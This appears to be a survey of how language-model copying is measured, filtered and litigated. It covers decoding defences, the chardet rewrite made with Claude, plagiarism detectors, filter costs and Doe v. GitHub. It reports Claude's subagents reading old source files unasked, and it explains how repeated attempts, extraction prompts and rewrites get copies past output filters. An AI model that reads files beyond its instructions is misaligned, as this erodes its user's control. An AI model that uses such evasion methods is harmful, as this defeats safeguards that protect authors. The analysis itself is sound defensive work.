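Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, describe TokenSwap, which uses a small model to choose among common words such as "the" and "in". Small models memorize little, so the small model often picks a different word from the one in the memorized text. Under the assumptions of their proof, the chance that a memorized passage of *l* tokens remains extractable is at most

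e^(−γ(1 − β)l)

where γ is the share of tokens that are common words, and β is how predictable the choice among those words is, on average. If γ is 0.3 and β is 0.5, the limit for a 50-token passage is e^(−7.5), or about 0.06%.

This limit applies only to exact copies, so a passage with one "the" changed to "a" counts as a success. In practice, TokenSwap also reduced near-exact copying. Prashant and colleagues trained a model for 50 passes over 2,000 short stories, after which it reproduced 83% of them exactly. TokenSwap reduced this to 0.1% and lowered a measure of the longest sequence of words shared in the same order from 0.89 to 0.19. On abstracts of mathematics papers, where the wording is more predictable, the same measure fell less, from 0.98 to 0.38.

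He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pair a capable "risky" model with a "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, their method multiplies the two models' probabilities after raising them to powers that add up to 1:

p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^(λ/(1 + λ)) × p_risky(token)^(1/(1 + λ))

When λ is 0, the result comes from the risky model alone. As λ increases, the result moves towards the safe model. The software chooses the smallest λ that keeps the result's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the safe model within a budget. This divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The user sets the budget as an average of *k* per token, and any unused budget carries over to later tokens.

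The guarantee is that the total divergence over *T* tokens stays within kT. To see what this means for copying, suppose the safe model would write a given *T*-token opening with probability *r*. A standard inequality then limits the chance that the combined model writes it:

P(copy) ≤ (kT + ln 2) / ln(1/r)

Suppose the safe model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 5%. Then ln(1/r) is about 150. With *k* = 0.1, the chance of a copy is at most 3.8%. With *k* = 1, the limit is 34%, and with *k* = 3, the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. He et al. tested values of *k* from 0.1 to 20, so at many of their settings the evidence for protection comes from experiments, not from the guarantee.

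He and colleagues used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels to measure both exact and near-duplicate copying. They looked for settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models. With Llama 3.1 70B and a small safe model, Anchored Decoding reached this level with a fluency score of 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for MemFree. In a separate test of short biographies, web searches supported 53% of its claims, compared with 37% for MemFree. MemFree reached the 75% level with only one of the six model pairs. But its index in this test held just one retrieved passage per prompt, so MemFree might have done better with a complete index.

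This type of guarantee also faces a theoretical objection. Anchored Decoding satisfies a version of near access-freeness, which limits how far a model can depart from one that never had access to the copyrighted work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable word-for-word copying. In one of its constructions, a prompt containing only a work's ideas, and none of its wording, makes the model reproduce the work. In another, a fixed series of prompts extracts the training data a few bits at a time. Each answer stays within the limit, which applies to individual prompts rather than the whole series.

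Cohen designed these models to show that the definition is too weak, but notes that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Cohen's proposed replacement compares a user working with the real model to a user working with a model trained without the copyrighted work or anything derived from it. If the user would be very unlikely to copy the work with the second model, the definition guarantees that they are also unlikely to copy it with the real one. This protects people who copy by accident but not those who deliberately prompt for a copy.

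Cohen proves that differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each item in the data, meets this standard if the developer first removes repeated copies and derivatives of each copyrighted work. Cohen accepts that preparing data this thoroughly is unrealistic for large general-purpose models, though it may be possible in narrower settings.

Other methods offer no formal guarantee. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2026) looks for internal features of a model that are more active on copyrighted text than on general text, and switches them off when their activity passes a set level. The paper compares pairs of methods on news articles and counts how often each method's output is less similar to the source. With Gemma 2, SCOPE won 71.7% of its comparisons and MemFree won 64.5% of its own. These scores are relative, so they don't show how much copying remained.

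*CopyShield* (2026) compares three kinds of defence and finds that none specifically suppresses non-literal copying. The defence that left the least non-literal copying, with 1 flagged output in 200, intervenes in a model's internal activity. It intervened in 84% of the non-literal tests and also interfered with 16% of ordinary questions, so it avoided copying largely through broad blocking.

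## What does a source check show after a deliberate rewrite?

BloomScrub rewrites an answer only until its quotations are short enough. Someone who deliberately rewrites a whole program can change much more, and may then cite a low similarity score as evidence that the new program is independent. The dispute over chardet is an unusually well-documented example, because its maintainer published the scores and the record of how the AI agent worked.

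### The chardet rewrite

Chardet guesses which character encoding a file uses, so that software can read its text correctly. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 as a Python port of a Mozilla detector, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. According to Blanchard, programmers download it over 130 million times a month, but its LGPL license kept it out of Python's standard library. Version 7.0.0, an MIT-licensed rewrite, appeared on March 2, 2026. Chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes it as a drop-in replacement with the same name and public interface. The rewrite took five days, with Blanchard writing the requirements and Anthropic's Claude generating the code.

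Pilgrim objected two days after the release. He argued that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code, so this was not a clean-room implementation, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). In a clean room, one team reads the original program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the specification.

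Blanchard conceded that no such separation had existed, but called a clean room "a means to an end", the end being code that does not derive from the original (Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*). Blanchard argued that direct measurement, in this case JPlag's score of at most about 1.3%, could demonstrate this just as well.

### What the transcripts show

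Blanchard first replied that the work had begun in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". Willison pointed out that the published plan showed Claude consulting one of the old files. Blanchard later released the full transcripts, with a log of each time old source code entered Claude's context, which is the text available to the model as it writes.

| Date | Old files Claude read | Who chose to read them | What Claude used |
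|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| February 25 | `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard | Character substitutions, and which languages use which encodings |
| February 26 | `__init__.py` from two releases | Claude, for a speed comparison Blanchard had requested | Names and types of parameters |
| February 27 | `universaldetector.py`, `__init__.py` | Claude's subagents | Default values, public attributes and a table of encoding names |

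In the last and most serious entry, subagents (helpers that an agent starts to handle parts of a task) read all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` without Blanchard asking them to. Claude had already written the detection engine by then, and Git attributed 510 of the file's lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. The log shows no access to the files that did most of the detection, such as the state machines and frequency tables.

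The log can't show what Claude learned in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe chardet from memory, Claude explained the design of the state machines in detail, but made mistakes about other components and invented names for some states. Claude had therefore learned much of the old architecture before the project began, and no transcript can establish whether that knowledge shaped particular lines of the new code.

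### What the scores measured

JPlag converts programs into tokens, ignoring names and layout, and looks for sequences of tokens that two programs share. It found three matches between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, totalling 47 tokens. One paired two blocks of import statements, another paired two routine command-line set-ups, and the third paired a list of language codes with unrelated code. This is good evidence that 7.0.0 contains no substantial stretch of old code that Claude copied, with or without renaming.

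Blanchard also reports an average score of 0.04%, but the maximum of 1.30% is more informative because averages, like Jaccard similarity, understate copying when one program is much larger than the other. For example, the detection code carried over unchanged between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0. The maximum was 80%, but the average was only 3.3% because Blanchard had added a large amount of other material.

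Copydetect, a tool that uses winnowing, found an overlap that was not among JPlag's three matches. The new `detector.py` was 10% similar to the old `universaldetector.py`, partly because both contained a table of equivalent encoding names. Blanchard argues that any such library would need this table, since the equivalences are facts. But the log shows that Claude's subagents had extracted a table of encoding names from the old file, so they may have carried it over. The similarity score is consistent with both explanations.

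Blanchard also reports that Git credits no line of 7.0.0 to Pilgrim. This adds little, because Git credits a rewritten line to whoever committed the new version, even if its logic came from someone else.

### Fontana's view and what it leaves open

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that 7.0.0 had to stay under the LGPL. In a comment that Willison quotes, Fontana wrote that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions in the new code. In a discussion that Beasley (2026) started on a Fedora Linux mailing list, Fontana was more doubtful about applying the MIT license to code that might have no copyright because an AI wrote it. Blanchard then switched to 0BSD, a license that doesn't require users to keep a notice.

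In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker considers Fontana's copyright analysis probably right but notes that Blanchard could not unlearn the old code. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, posted as bkuhn that the organisation was analysing the case and that commercial users should call their lawyers.

Fontana's argument is about what survived in the new code, while Pilgrim's is about how Blanchard and Claude produced it. JPlag's score supports Fontana's argument by showing that little or no text survived, but it is almost no evidence against Pilgrim's. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into another programming language, Lisp. The translation would score very low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original.

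### How much a low score is worth

Moumoula and colleagues collected 69 rewrites of six Python projects by agents that had access to the original code, and tested whether each rewrite still behaved like its original. In the first 15, five agents rewrote the same project under three instructions. The median JPlag similarity was 64% when the agents had to keep the file layout, 51% when they also had to change the programming style, and 22% when they had to use a new architecture. JPlag can therefore still detect many rewrites that keep the original's structure, although similarity varied widely between agents.

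The other 54 rewrites all had new architectures. The 22 that scored no higher than unrelated projects can make up 41% of them, which gives a rough limit on the value of a low score. Even if every independent program scored that low, a low score would multiply the odds of independence by at most

1 / 0.41 ≈ 2.5

Someone who had thought independence and derivation equally likely would then favour independence by about five to two. That ratio comes from only six projects, so it illustrates the size of the effect but can't be used as the odds for chardet.

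The lowest score among the 54 rewrites was 1.8%, compared with 1.3% for chardet 7.0.0. But rewrites of different projects had a median similarity of 3% to each other. Scores that low mostly reflect common coding habits, so the gap between 1.8% and 1.3% is weak evidence of where the code came from.

A single score is also a poor predictor of the same agent's next score. Claude rewrote one project three times under identical instructions, and the results scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Across all 54 rewrites, differences between identical runs accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, while the choice of agent accounted for 0.1%. Someone could therefore run an agent several times and publish only the version with the lowest score. Each of the 18 combinations of project and agent produced at least one score below 25% in three runs, so a score below 25% means nothing if it could be the lowest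 of three. Moumoula and colleagues recommend asking how many versions an agent produced and how the published one was chosen.

The researchers also looked for other traces of the original, such as the outside libraries it used. The rewrites shared 54% of these libraries on average, compared with 10% for unrelated projects. But one of the researchers also wrote a separate implementation of each project without copying from it, and these shared 54% too. Any face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same image-processing libraries. The comparison is weak, because each project had only one such implementation and its author had read the originals. It still shows that a supposed sign of copying needs testing against other programs that do the same job. In this study, only the session records showed that the agents had used the original.

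### Detectors on rewritten code

Renaming alone doesn't defeat detectors such as JPlag, but structural changes break up the matches they look for. In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) tested two defences on programs from university courses. One removes statements that have no effect and restores a standard order. The other joins short matches that are close together.

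Copies are easier to pick out when they are typically much more similar to their sources than unrelated programs are to each other. Compared with ordinary JPlag, the defences widened this gap in similarity by up to 99.65 percentage points for copies with inserted statements, up to 22 points for restructured copies and up to 19 points for copies that an AI had rewritten. These are the best results, so typical gains were smaller. The pattern makes sense because inserted statements leave the original sequence in place for the detector to recover, while a language model can replace it.

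Sağlam and Schmid avoided a fixed threshold because a researcher who sets one after seeing the scores can make a favoured detector look better than it is.

### Detectors on rewritten prose

A prose rewrite can keep a paper's method while replacing all of its wording. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed significantly from existing work. These documents did not credit their sources, and built-in plagiarism detectors missed them. The source papers' own authors cross-checked the reported cases. In separate experiments, Gupta and Pruthi had a model plagiarise ideas deliberately, and automated detectors were again inadequate.

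A search system finds the source more easily when it looks for shared subject matter as well as shared wording. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams had to find the sources of 200 papers among 100,000 articles. Language models had synthesized each paper from two to four real ones.

| Method | Share of sources among the first 10 results |
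|---|---|
| Best team's system | 85.4% |
| Keyword search | 57.7% |
| Embedding search | 44.5% |
| Matching numbers | 17.0% |

Keyword search beat embedding search, probably because paraphrasing often leaves specialised terms unchanged. The winning team combined the two methods and searched for each sentence separately. Its system nearly always ranked one correct source first, so when it missed one of a paper's sources, it had usually found another.

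The organisers had selected papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources, which made the task easier. They also built a second set without this selection, using one model and three sources per paper. They did not run the winning system on this set. The best system they did run found 79.7% of the sources, and keyword search found 55.0%. Every paper in both sets had sources in the collection, so the results can't show how often these systems would wrongly flag an original paper. A person would also have to read the ten results to decide whether the new paper had taken ideas from any of them.

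### Why no matcher can recognise every rewrite

A check could instead compare what programs do, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits this approach. The theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is "gives the same result as this indexed function for every input".

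A short example shows why. Suppose the index contains a function that always returns 0. Take any program M and any input x, and build a second function that runs M on x before returning 0:

```python
def indexed(n):
    return 0

def candidate(n):
    run(M, x)    # may never finish
    return 0
```

If M eventually stops, the two functions behave identically, but if M runs forever, `candidate` never returns. A procedure that could always determine whether the two functions behave identically could therefore determine whether M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program and input.

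Any tool that looks for same-function copies must therefore give a wrong answer, or none, for some programs. The theorem doesn't imply that such failures are common. Many pairs of programs are simple enough to prove equivalent, and one test that gives different results proves that two programs differ. But matching results, however many, can't prove that they agree on every possible input. Moumoula and colleagues' tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the original programs.

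Even a perfect test of behaviour would not show where code came from. The separate implementations in the study passed the same tests as the rewrites, so a check based on behaviour alone would wrongly mark them as copies. A derived program can also behave differently from its source. According to chardet's changelog, version 7.0.0 was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than 6.0.0 on its 2,179 test files, so the two versions must disagree on about 50 files or more. A test for identical behaviour would classify them as different programs, whether or not one derives from the other.

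Sometimes an outsider can compare only how programs behave. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) reports that the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to build early replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. Adobe keeps its source code private, so a check against an index of public code cannot match it.

### Repeated attempts

A filter that rarely misses can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent probability *m* of going undetected, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

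1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a check misses 6% of rewrites and someone makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. This example is illustrative and doesn't measure any actual filter. CENTRIS reported a 6% miss rate, but for ordinary reuse of libraries, not attempts to avoid detection.

| Miss rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
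|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 27% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 20 attempts, a filter could miss no more than about one attempt in 400.

These figures assume that each attempt is independent. If a filter always catches copies from 94% of sources and always misses the rest, retrying with a source it catches will never work. Resubmitting the same text to an exact-match filter also gives the same result. But someone who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

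The rewriting experiment fits the formula fairly well. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25%. If runs were independent, three runs would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one such score, and all 18 combinations produced one. When a rewrite also had to pass the behaviour tests, the formula predicts success in about 17 combinations, and 16 succeeded. Both failures involved the same speech program, for which two of the agents failed the tests every time. Researchers have also extracted long passages of copyrighted books from deployed commercial models despite their safeguards.

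One response is to limit the number of attempts. In the 6% example, if an operator suspends a user after three matches, the user's chance of getting a copy through before being suspended falls to 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%. The limit is less effective if one person can open several accounts, and it could lead the operator to suspend innocent users who write common code such as FizzBuzz. It offers no protection when people can run the detector themselves, and anyone can run JPlag on their own computer as often as they like.

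Another reply is to hide the filter's results so that users can't tell which attempts it caught. Blocking a match would reveal the result, so the system has to deliver the output as usual and log the match for later review. The copy therefore reaches the user. Secrecy also prevents honest programmers from learning which license they need to follow.

An operator can reduce this conflict by showing users individual matches and watching the log for long series of them. In the 6% example, someone who makes 20 attempts leaves about 19 matches in the log, which are much easier to notice than the one copy that got through.

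## What does it cost to check every output?

An exact-match check adds little to the cost of generating an output. It costs much more to review the matches and to keep the index complete as new material appears. A filter that blocks ordinary phrases also makes some answers worse for users.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, measured how much MemFree slows a model. With the filter, Llama 2 7B generated text at 92–94% of its normal speed and Llama 2 70B at 99%. The larger model spends longer on each token, so MemFree's lookup is probably a smaller share of the total time. They also tested R-CAD, which runs the model a second time with the protected passage in its context and lowers the probability of words the passage makes more likely. R-CAD cut generation to 53% of normal speed.

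### Time and storage

The figures below come from different tasks and different hardware, so they show the scale of each cost but don't rank the systems.

| System and date | What it searched or checked | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree's filter, 2022 | 10-grams from 800 GB of text, on one processor core | 1.6 GB for repeated 10-grams, 40.5 GB for all | 49.8 milliseconds for 10,000 lookups |
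| MemFree with Llama 2, 2024 | News articles and books | | Generation 1–8% slower |
| Copilot's code referencing, after August 2023 | Billions of files | Not published | Budget of 10–20 milliseconds |
| OLMoTrace, 2025 | 4.6 trillion tokens, for answers averaging 458 tokens | 40 TB of solid-state disks | 4.46 seconds per answer |
| Infini-gram mini, 2025 | Web text, in collections of up to 17 TB | 20 TB for 46 TB of text | Up to 0.4 seconds for 10 characters, 8–25 seconds for 1,000 |
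| Fingerprint search by Gurioli and colleagues, 2026 | Test collections of up to 100,000 code snippets | | 0.35–7.41 milliseconds |
| CENTRIS, 2021 | 80 billion lines of code | 49 million distinct functions | Under a minute per project, once the index exists |
| SourcererCC, tested in 2021 | 1 billion lines of code | Ran out of memory on larger collections | About three weeks |
| Manual review of CENTRIS's results, 2021 | 6,931 reported components | | Two people for two weeks |

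A MemFree lookup takes about 5 microseconds. Ippolito and colleagues counted an average of 42 lookups per 50-token output, so checking one output takes about 0.2 milliseconds. They kept their Bloom filter to 1.6 GB, rather than the 40.5 GB needed for the full corpus, by leaving out rare text. By the Bloom filter formula, at a 1% error rate, the full filter would hold about 34 billion distinct 10-grams and the smaller one about 1.3 billion, so the smaller filter omits about 96% of them.

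OLMoTrace is slower because it searches the full training text. Liu and colleagues estimate that each token of an answer requires 960 disk reads, because the search takes about 40 steps through the sorted list in each of the index's 12 parts, with two reads per step. Their disks can handle up to 80,000 reads a second, enough for about 83 tokens. At 4.46 seconds per answer, one machine running continuously could trace about 19,000 answers a day. A service delivering a million answers a day would need at least 52 such machines. To save time, OLMoTrace also retrieves only ten documents, chosen at random, when more than ten contain a span, so the original source may not be among them.

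A wait of several seconds is acceptable for a tool that annotates a finished answer, but a programmer would have typed past an inline suggestion by then. This is why GitHub's design target is much shorter, at 10–20 milliseconds. GitHub hasn't published how it meets that target. Its filter saves some work by skipping suggestions shorter than about 150 characters, so it can't catch short copies.

A suffix array like OLMoTrace's is about six times the size of the text it indexes. The compressed index in *Infini-gram mini* is 0.44 times the size of the text, so indexing 46 TB of text takes 20 TB instead of about 274 TB. Searching the compressed index is slower because the software has to reconstruct parts of the suffix array and the text during each search.

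With winnowing, search time grows slightly faster than the index. Gurioli and colleagues fitted this curve to their measurements, where *N* is the number of indexed snippets:

time ∝ N^1.057

Each tenfold increase in the index makes a search about 11 times slower. At that rate, a 3-millisecond search would take about 50 seconds in an index 10,000 times as large. Ignoring common hashes speeds up the search but can make it miss the true source. When Gurioli and colleagues lowered the cutoff for ignoring a hash from 2% of documents to 0.1%, the search time fell from 7.41 to 0.35 milliseconds, but the search missed the true source about two thirds of the time.

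Embedding search scales much better because its time grows with the logarithm of the index size. Gurioli and colleagues extrapolate that a search would take less than a second with billions of snippets, although they tested its accuracy on no more than 100,000. If each of the 1,024 numbers in an embedding takes 4 bytes, an index of a billion snippets needs about 4 TB. The encoder also has to process every snippet before the first search.

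Woo and colleagues report that the code scanner CENTRIS takes under a minute per project, and they contrast this with three weeks for SourcererCC, the matching software behind DéjàVu. Much of that gap arises because CENTRIS was reusing an index it had already built. It needs about a minute to index a million lines, so a billion lines would take about 17 hours. CENTRIS is therefore roughly 30 times faster than SourcererCC on a first scan, and the far larger advantage applies only to later scans.

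CENTRIS saves time by storing each function only once. Successive versions of a project repeat most of their code, so this reduced 2.2 billion functions to 49 million without losing anything. It also compares whole functions instead of lines, which is faster but misses short excerpts from a function.

Rewriting an output takes far more computing than looking it up. With BloomScrub, a model has to generate the whole answer again for each rewrite. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on news articles, around 20% of unprotected outputs contained a quote of more than 100 characters and would need a rewrite if that were the threshold. They had trained the model to copy, so ordinary use would require far fewer rewrites. The operator pays for the extra computing, and the user has to wait for the answer to pass the last check before the system can show any of it.

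### Reviewing the matches

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are copies. If it has a recall of 94%, the figure CENTRIS reports, and wrongly flags 1% of original outputs, it will flag 94 of the copies and 99 of the 9,900 originals. Slightly more than half of the flagged outputs will be original.

The general formula is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where *r* is the recall, *b* is the share of outputs that are copies, and *f* is the share of originals that the filter flags. In the example, precision is 94/193, or 49%. To reach 90%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one original in 1,000.

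The 1% in this example applies to whole outputs, not to single lookups in a Bloom filter.

The manual review of CENTRIS's results gives a rough idea of how long such work takes. If the two reviewers each worked ten eight-hour days, each checked about 350 results a day, or one every 83 seconds. At that pace, the 193 flags in the example would take about four and a half hours. A service with a million outputs a day and the same error rates would produce 19,300 flags a day and need about 56 full-time reviewers.

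Most organisations would probably be slower than Woo and colleagues, who knew the tool well and only had to decide whether one project contained code from another. They could often tell from file paths and comments, which a model's output usually lacks. A person reviewing an output may also have to work out which license applies and whether the match is long enough to matter.

The operator decides who reviews the matches. If the system blocks every match, nobody has to review anything, but users lose the 99 original outputs along with the 94 copies. If it labels matches, as code referencing does, each programmer has to judge their own. If it only logs them, the operator's staff or whoever reviews the finished code has to judge them.

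Language models could do some of the checking. Gurioli and colleagues had three models rate the similarity of 1,262 pairs, each made up of a code fragment and a retrieved snippet, on a five-point scale. All three gave the same score for 44% of pairs, and their scores were within one point of each other for 83%. When one of the models compared fragments with their true sources, its average rating was 3.5 for fragments of 7 tokens and 4.9 for fragments of 480 tokens. A model could therefore confirm many of the long matches, but a person would more often need to check the short ones.

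Review is worthwhile only if people act on the results. Woo and colleagues reported security flaws in copied code to the developers of five projects, including the game engine Godot, and say that the developers responded appropriately. Godot's developers fixed theirs immediately. But Woo and colleagues had first reproduced each flaw, so the developers received demonstrated problems rather than raw scanner alerts. A reviewer facing a long list of alerts, half of them false, has much less reason to take each one seriously.

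### Keeping the index up to date

An index starts going out of date as soon as the operator finishes it. *Infini-gram mini* reports the time and storage needed to add three early-2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each snapshot took 11 to 14 days on one server with 128 virtual processors and added 3.6 to 4.6 TB to the index. An operator who added one a month would need about 144 server-days and 48 TB of new storage a year. Indexing the entire archive, about a petabyte of text, would take an estimated 1,200 server-days and produce an index of roughly 440 TB.

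The operator can add each snapshot as a separate part without rebuilding the others. But every search has to cover every part, so checks take longer as the index grows. Searching for a 1,000-character string took 8 seconds in a collection with 15 parts and 25 seconds in one with 25.

An index of source code costs less to keep current, because a new release of a project usually contains few new functions, but some operators still don't update theirs. Microsoft's code-matching service doesn't cover code added to GitHub after April 2023. This saves Microsoft money, but the service's customers risk copying newer code without a warning.

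### Obtaining the training data

The most useful index for tracing a model's output would contain everything the model learned from. If the training data is open, building that index mainly takes computing. Gurioli and colleagues took their snippets from The Stack v2, the public dataset behind the code model StarCoder2. Each file already comes with any licenses a scanner detected and a permanent identifier that leads to its repository and revision history. An operator can index such a dataset once and then name the source of each match without collecting more data.

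Most commercial developers keep their training data secret. Outsiders can index the public web instead, at the cost described above, but that index would miss private and licensed material and include many pages that were not in the training data. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Gurioli and colleagues point out that a summary can't be searched like the corpus itself, so nobody can use it to look up a copied function.

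A developer could offer a search service without releasing the data. Gurioli and colleagues regard this as the minimum for responsible deployment. The developer could also give operators a Bloom filter, which BloomScrub uses instead of the protected texts when it runs. However, a Bloom filter doesn't show which text a match came from.

With any of these options, the developer would have to build the index and deal with what people find in it. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted, personal or toxic material in the training data easier to find. A developer that keeps its data secret avoids these problems, but users then can't trace the code they receive, and authors can't find out whether a model is reproducing their work.

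### Losing useful answers

A filter can also block phrases that anyone might use. Ippolito and colleagues tested this by looking up the reference answers to standard language tasks in MemFree's filter. The filter would have blocked part of the reference answer for 89% of summaries of US bills and 92% of summaries of medical papers. The blocked phrases included the names of laws, such as the "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", and of the football club Paris Saint-Germain F.C.

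Many of the blocked phrases were not in the training data. In the medical summaries, the filter matched 1.7% of 10-grams. Its designed error rate was 1%, so more than half of those matches were probably false. Even at these low rates, the filter affected most summaries because each one contained many 10-grams. MemFree makes the model substitute another token, which usually produces an odd word or a misspelled name.

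Checking every output would disadvantage speakers of some languages more than others. In a Russian task, the filter matched 43% of 10-grams and affected nearly every answer. This is probably because the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, splits Russian words into more pieces than English ones, so ten Russian tokens may be only two or three words.

The filter harms answers about the indexed material most. Wei and colleagues gave models news articles and asked questions about them, scoring each answer by the words it shared with the correct one. With MemFree, Llama 2 70B's score fell from 59.5 to 51.4 on articles in the index, but only from 62.4 to 60.1 on similar articles outside it. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't change. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on newer models for their work on SCOPE, and scores fell by 5 to 6 points on indexed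 articles and about 1 to 2 points on others. Someone asking what a particular indexed article reported is therefore more likely to get a worse answer than someone asking a general question.

Ippolito and colleagues suggest three remedies. An operator can leave laws and encyclopedias out of the index, but the filter then won't catch copies of them. The operator can also look for longer n-grams, but this lets longer copied passages through. The third remedy, reducing the error rate, is the only one that doesn't weaken the filter. Cutting false matches tenfold would enlarge the full filter only from 40.5 GB to about 61 GB. A lower error rate would not help with the names of laws, because those matches are real.

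## How much do courts, regulators and contracts rely on output filters?

Vendors' contracts rely heavily on output filters, and a few US judges have given them some weight. Courts, regulators and contracts have mostly relied on the fact that a company installed a filter, which suggests it took reasonable care. Showing that the filter works would also require measuring how many copies still get through.

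### The claim in Doe v. GitHub

The best-known lawsuit over AI-generated code didn't depend on an output filter. In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and the OpenAI model behind it, Codex. The programmers had published code under licenses that let others reuse it if they kept the author's name, the copyright notice and the license terms.

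US law calls these details copyright management information. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids anyone to intentionally remove or alter this information if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will enable or conceal infringement. The programmers argued that Copilot broke this rule by reproducing their code without the notices. They never brought a claim for copyright infringement itself. The first complaint put the damages at more than $9 billion, according to GitHub and Microsoft's *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025).

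A plaintiff in US federal court needs standing, which means an actual injury or a substantial risk of one. In May 2023 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, ruled that the risk of future copying was enough for the programmers to seek an injunction but not damages. The law firm Skadden (2023) reports that this ruling rested partly on allegations about GitHub's research into how often Copilot reproduced code. A company's measurements of its match rate can therefore be used as evidence against it.

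The programmers then tried to make Copilot produce their code. In one test, they typed the first 22 lines of a 54-line file, and Copilot added 18 more, which they called a "modified format" of the remaining 32. GitHub and Microsoft objected that no real user would write such a prompt. Judge Tigar ruled in January 2024 that three of the five programmers could seek damages, because a plaintiff can sue over an injury even if their own test produced it.

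Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim in the same ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He held that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes the notice from an identical copy, and the programmers had described their examples as variations or functional equivalents. In June he dismissed the claim for good because they still hadn't shown that Copilot was likely to produce identical code, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024).

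Under that rule, an exact-match filter would have blocked the outputs that could create liability. But on appeal, the programmers' lawyers, Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues (2025), pointed out in *Appellants' Reply Brief* that the companies now accepted that a copy need not be identical. The companies argued instead that differences are strong evidence that a model has written something new.

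### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On September 16, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) that the programmers had standing. The panel found that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution.

The claim failed because section 1202(b) forbids *removing* a notice, so there must be an existing copy to remove it from. The judges concluded that, on the programmers' own account, Copilot and Codex "create new works that never contained that information". They reached this conclusion even though the programmers' complaint included outputs they called "essentially verbatim".

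The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had stripped the notices from their code while preparing it for training. The judges declined to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it, so whether removing notices from training data violates the DMCA remains open.

CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting the companies. Its *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomes the decision but acknowledges that it is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code. Similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, and an operator can't assume that an output is lawful just because it differs from its source by a few characters.

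Two claims for breach of contract remain, one accusing the companies of violating open-source licenses and the other accusing GitHub of selling licensed code. Copilot's filter could matter more here, since the licenses require notices to accompany copies. Blocking a copy keeps it from appearing without its notice, and showing its license gives the user a chance to comply. But the filter would help only with the copies it recognizes.

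So far, the filter has had little visible influence on the case. The Northern District of California did not mention it in its January 2024 order. GitHub and Microsoft noted in their appeal brief that the programmers had acknowledged that users could switch it on. The Ninth Circuit's stated reason for rejecting the claim concerns how a model produces code, which the filter does not change. That reason provides no evidence about how many copies the filter misses.

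Some lawyers would tie liability more closely to what a filter can catch. In a *Stanford Law Review* note written before the appeal decision, Bersh (2026) proposed limiting section 1202 claims against language models to outputs that exactly match training data, because losing the notice is "technically avoidable" in those cases. This would give developers a clear target, but filters would miss copies with changed names, and section 1202 would no longer cover them.

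### US rulings that gave weight to safeguards

Filters mattered more in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had used to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, the US copyright exception that allows some copying without permission. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them. He compared this to Google Books' limits on how much of a book a reader can see.

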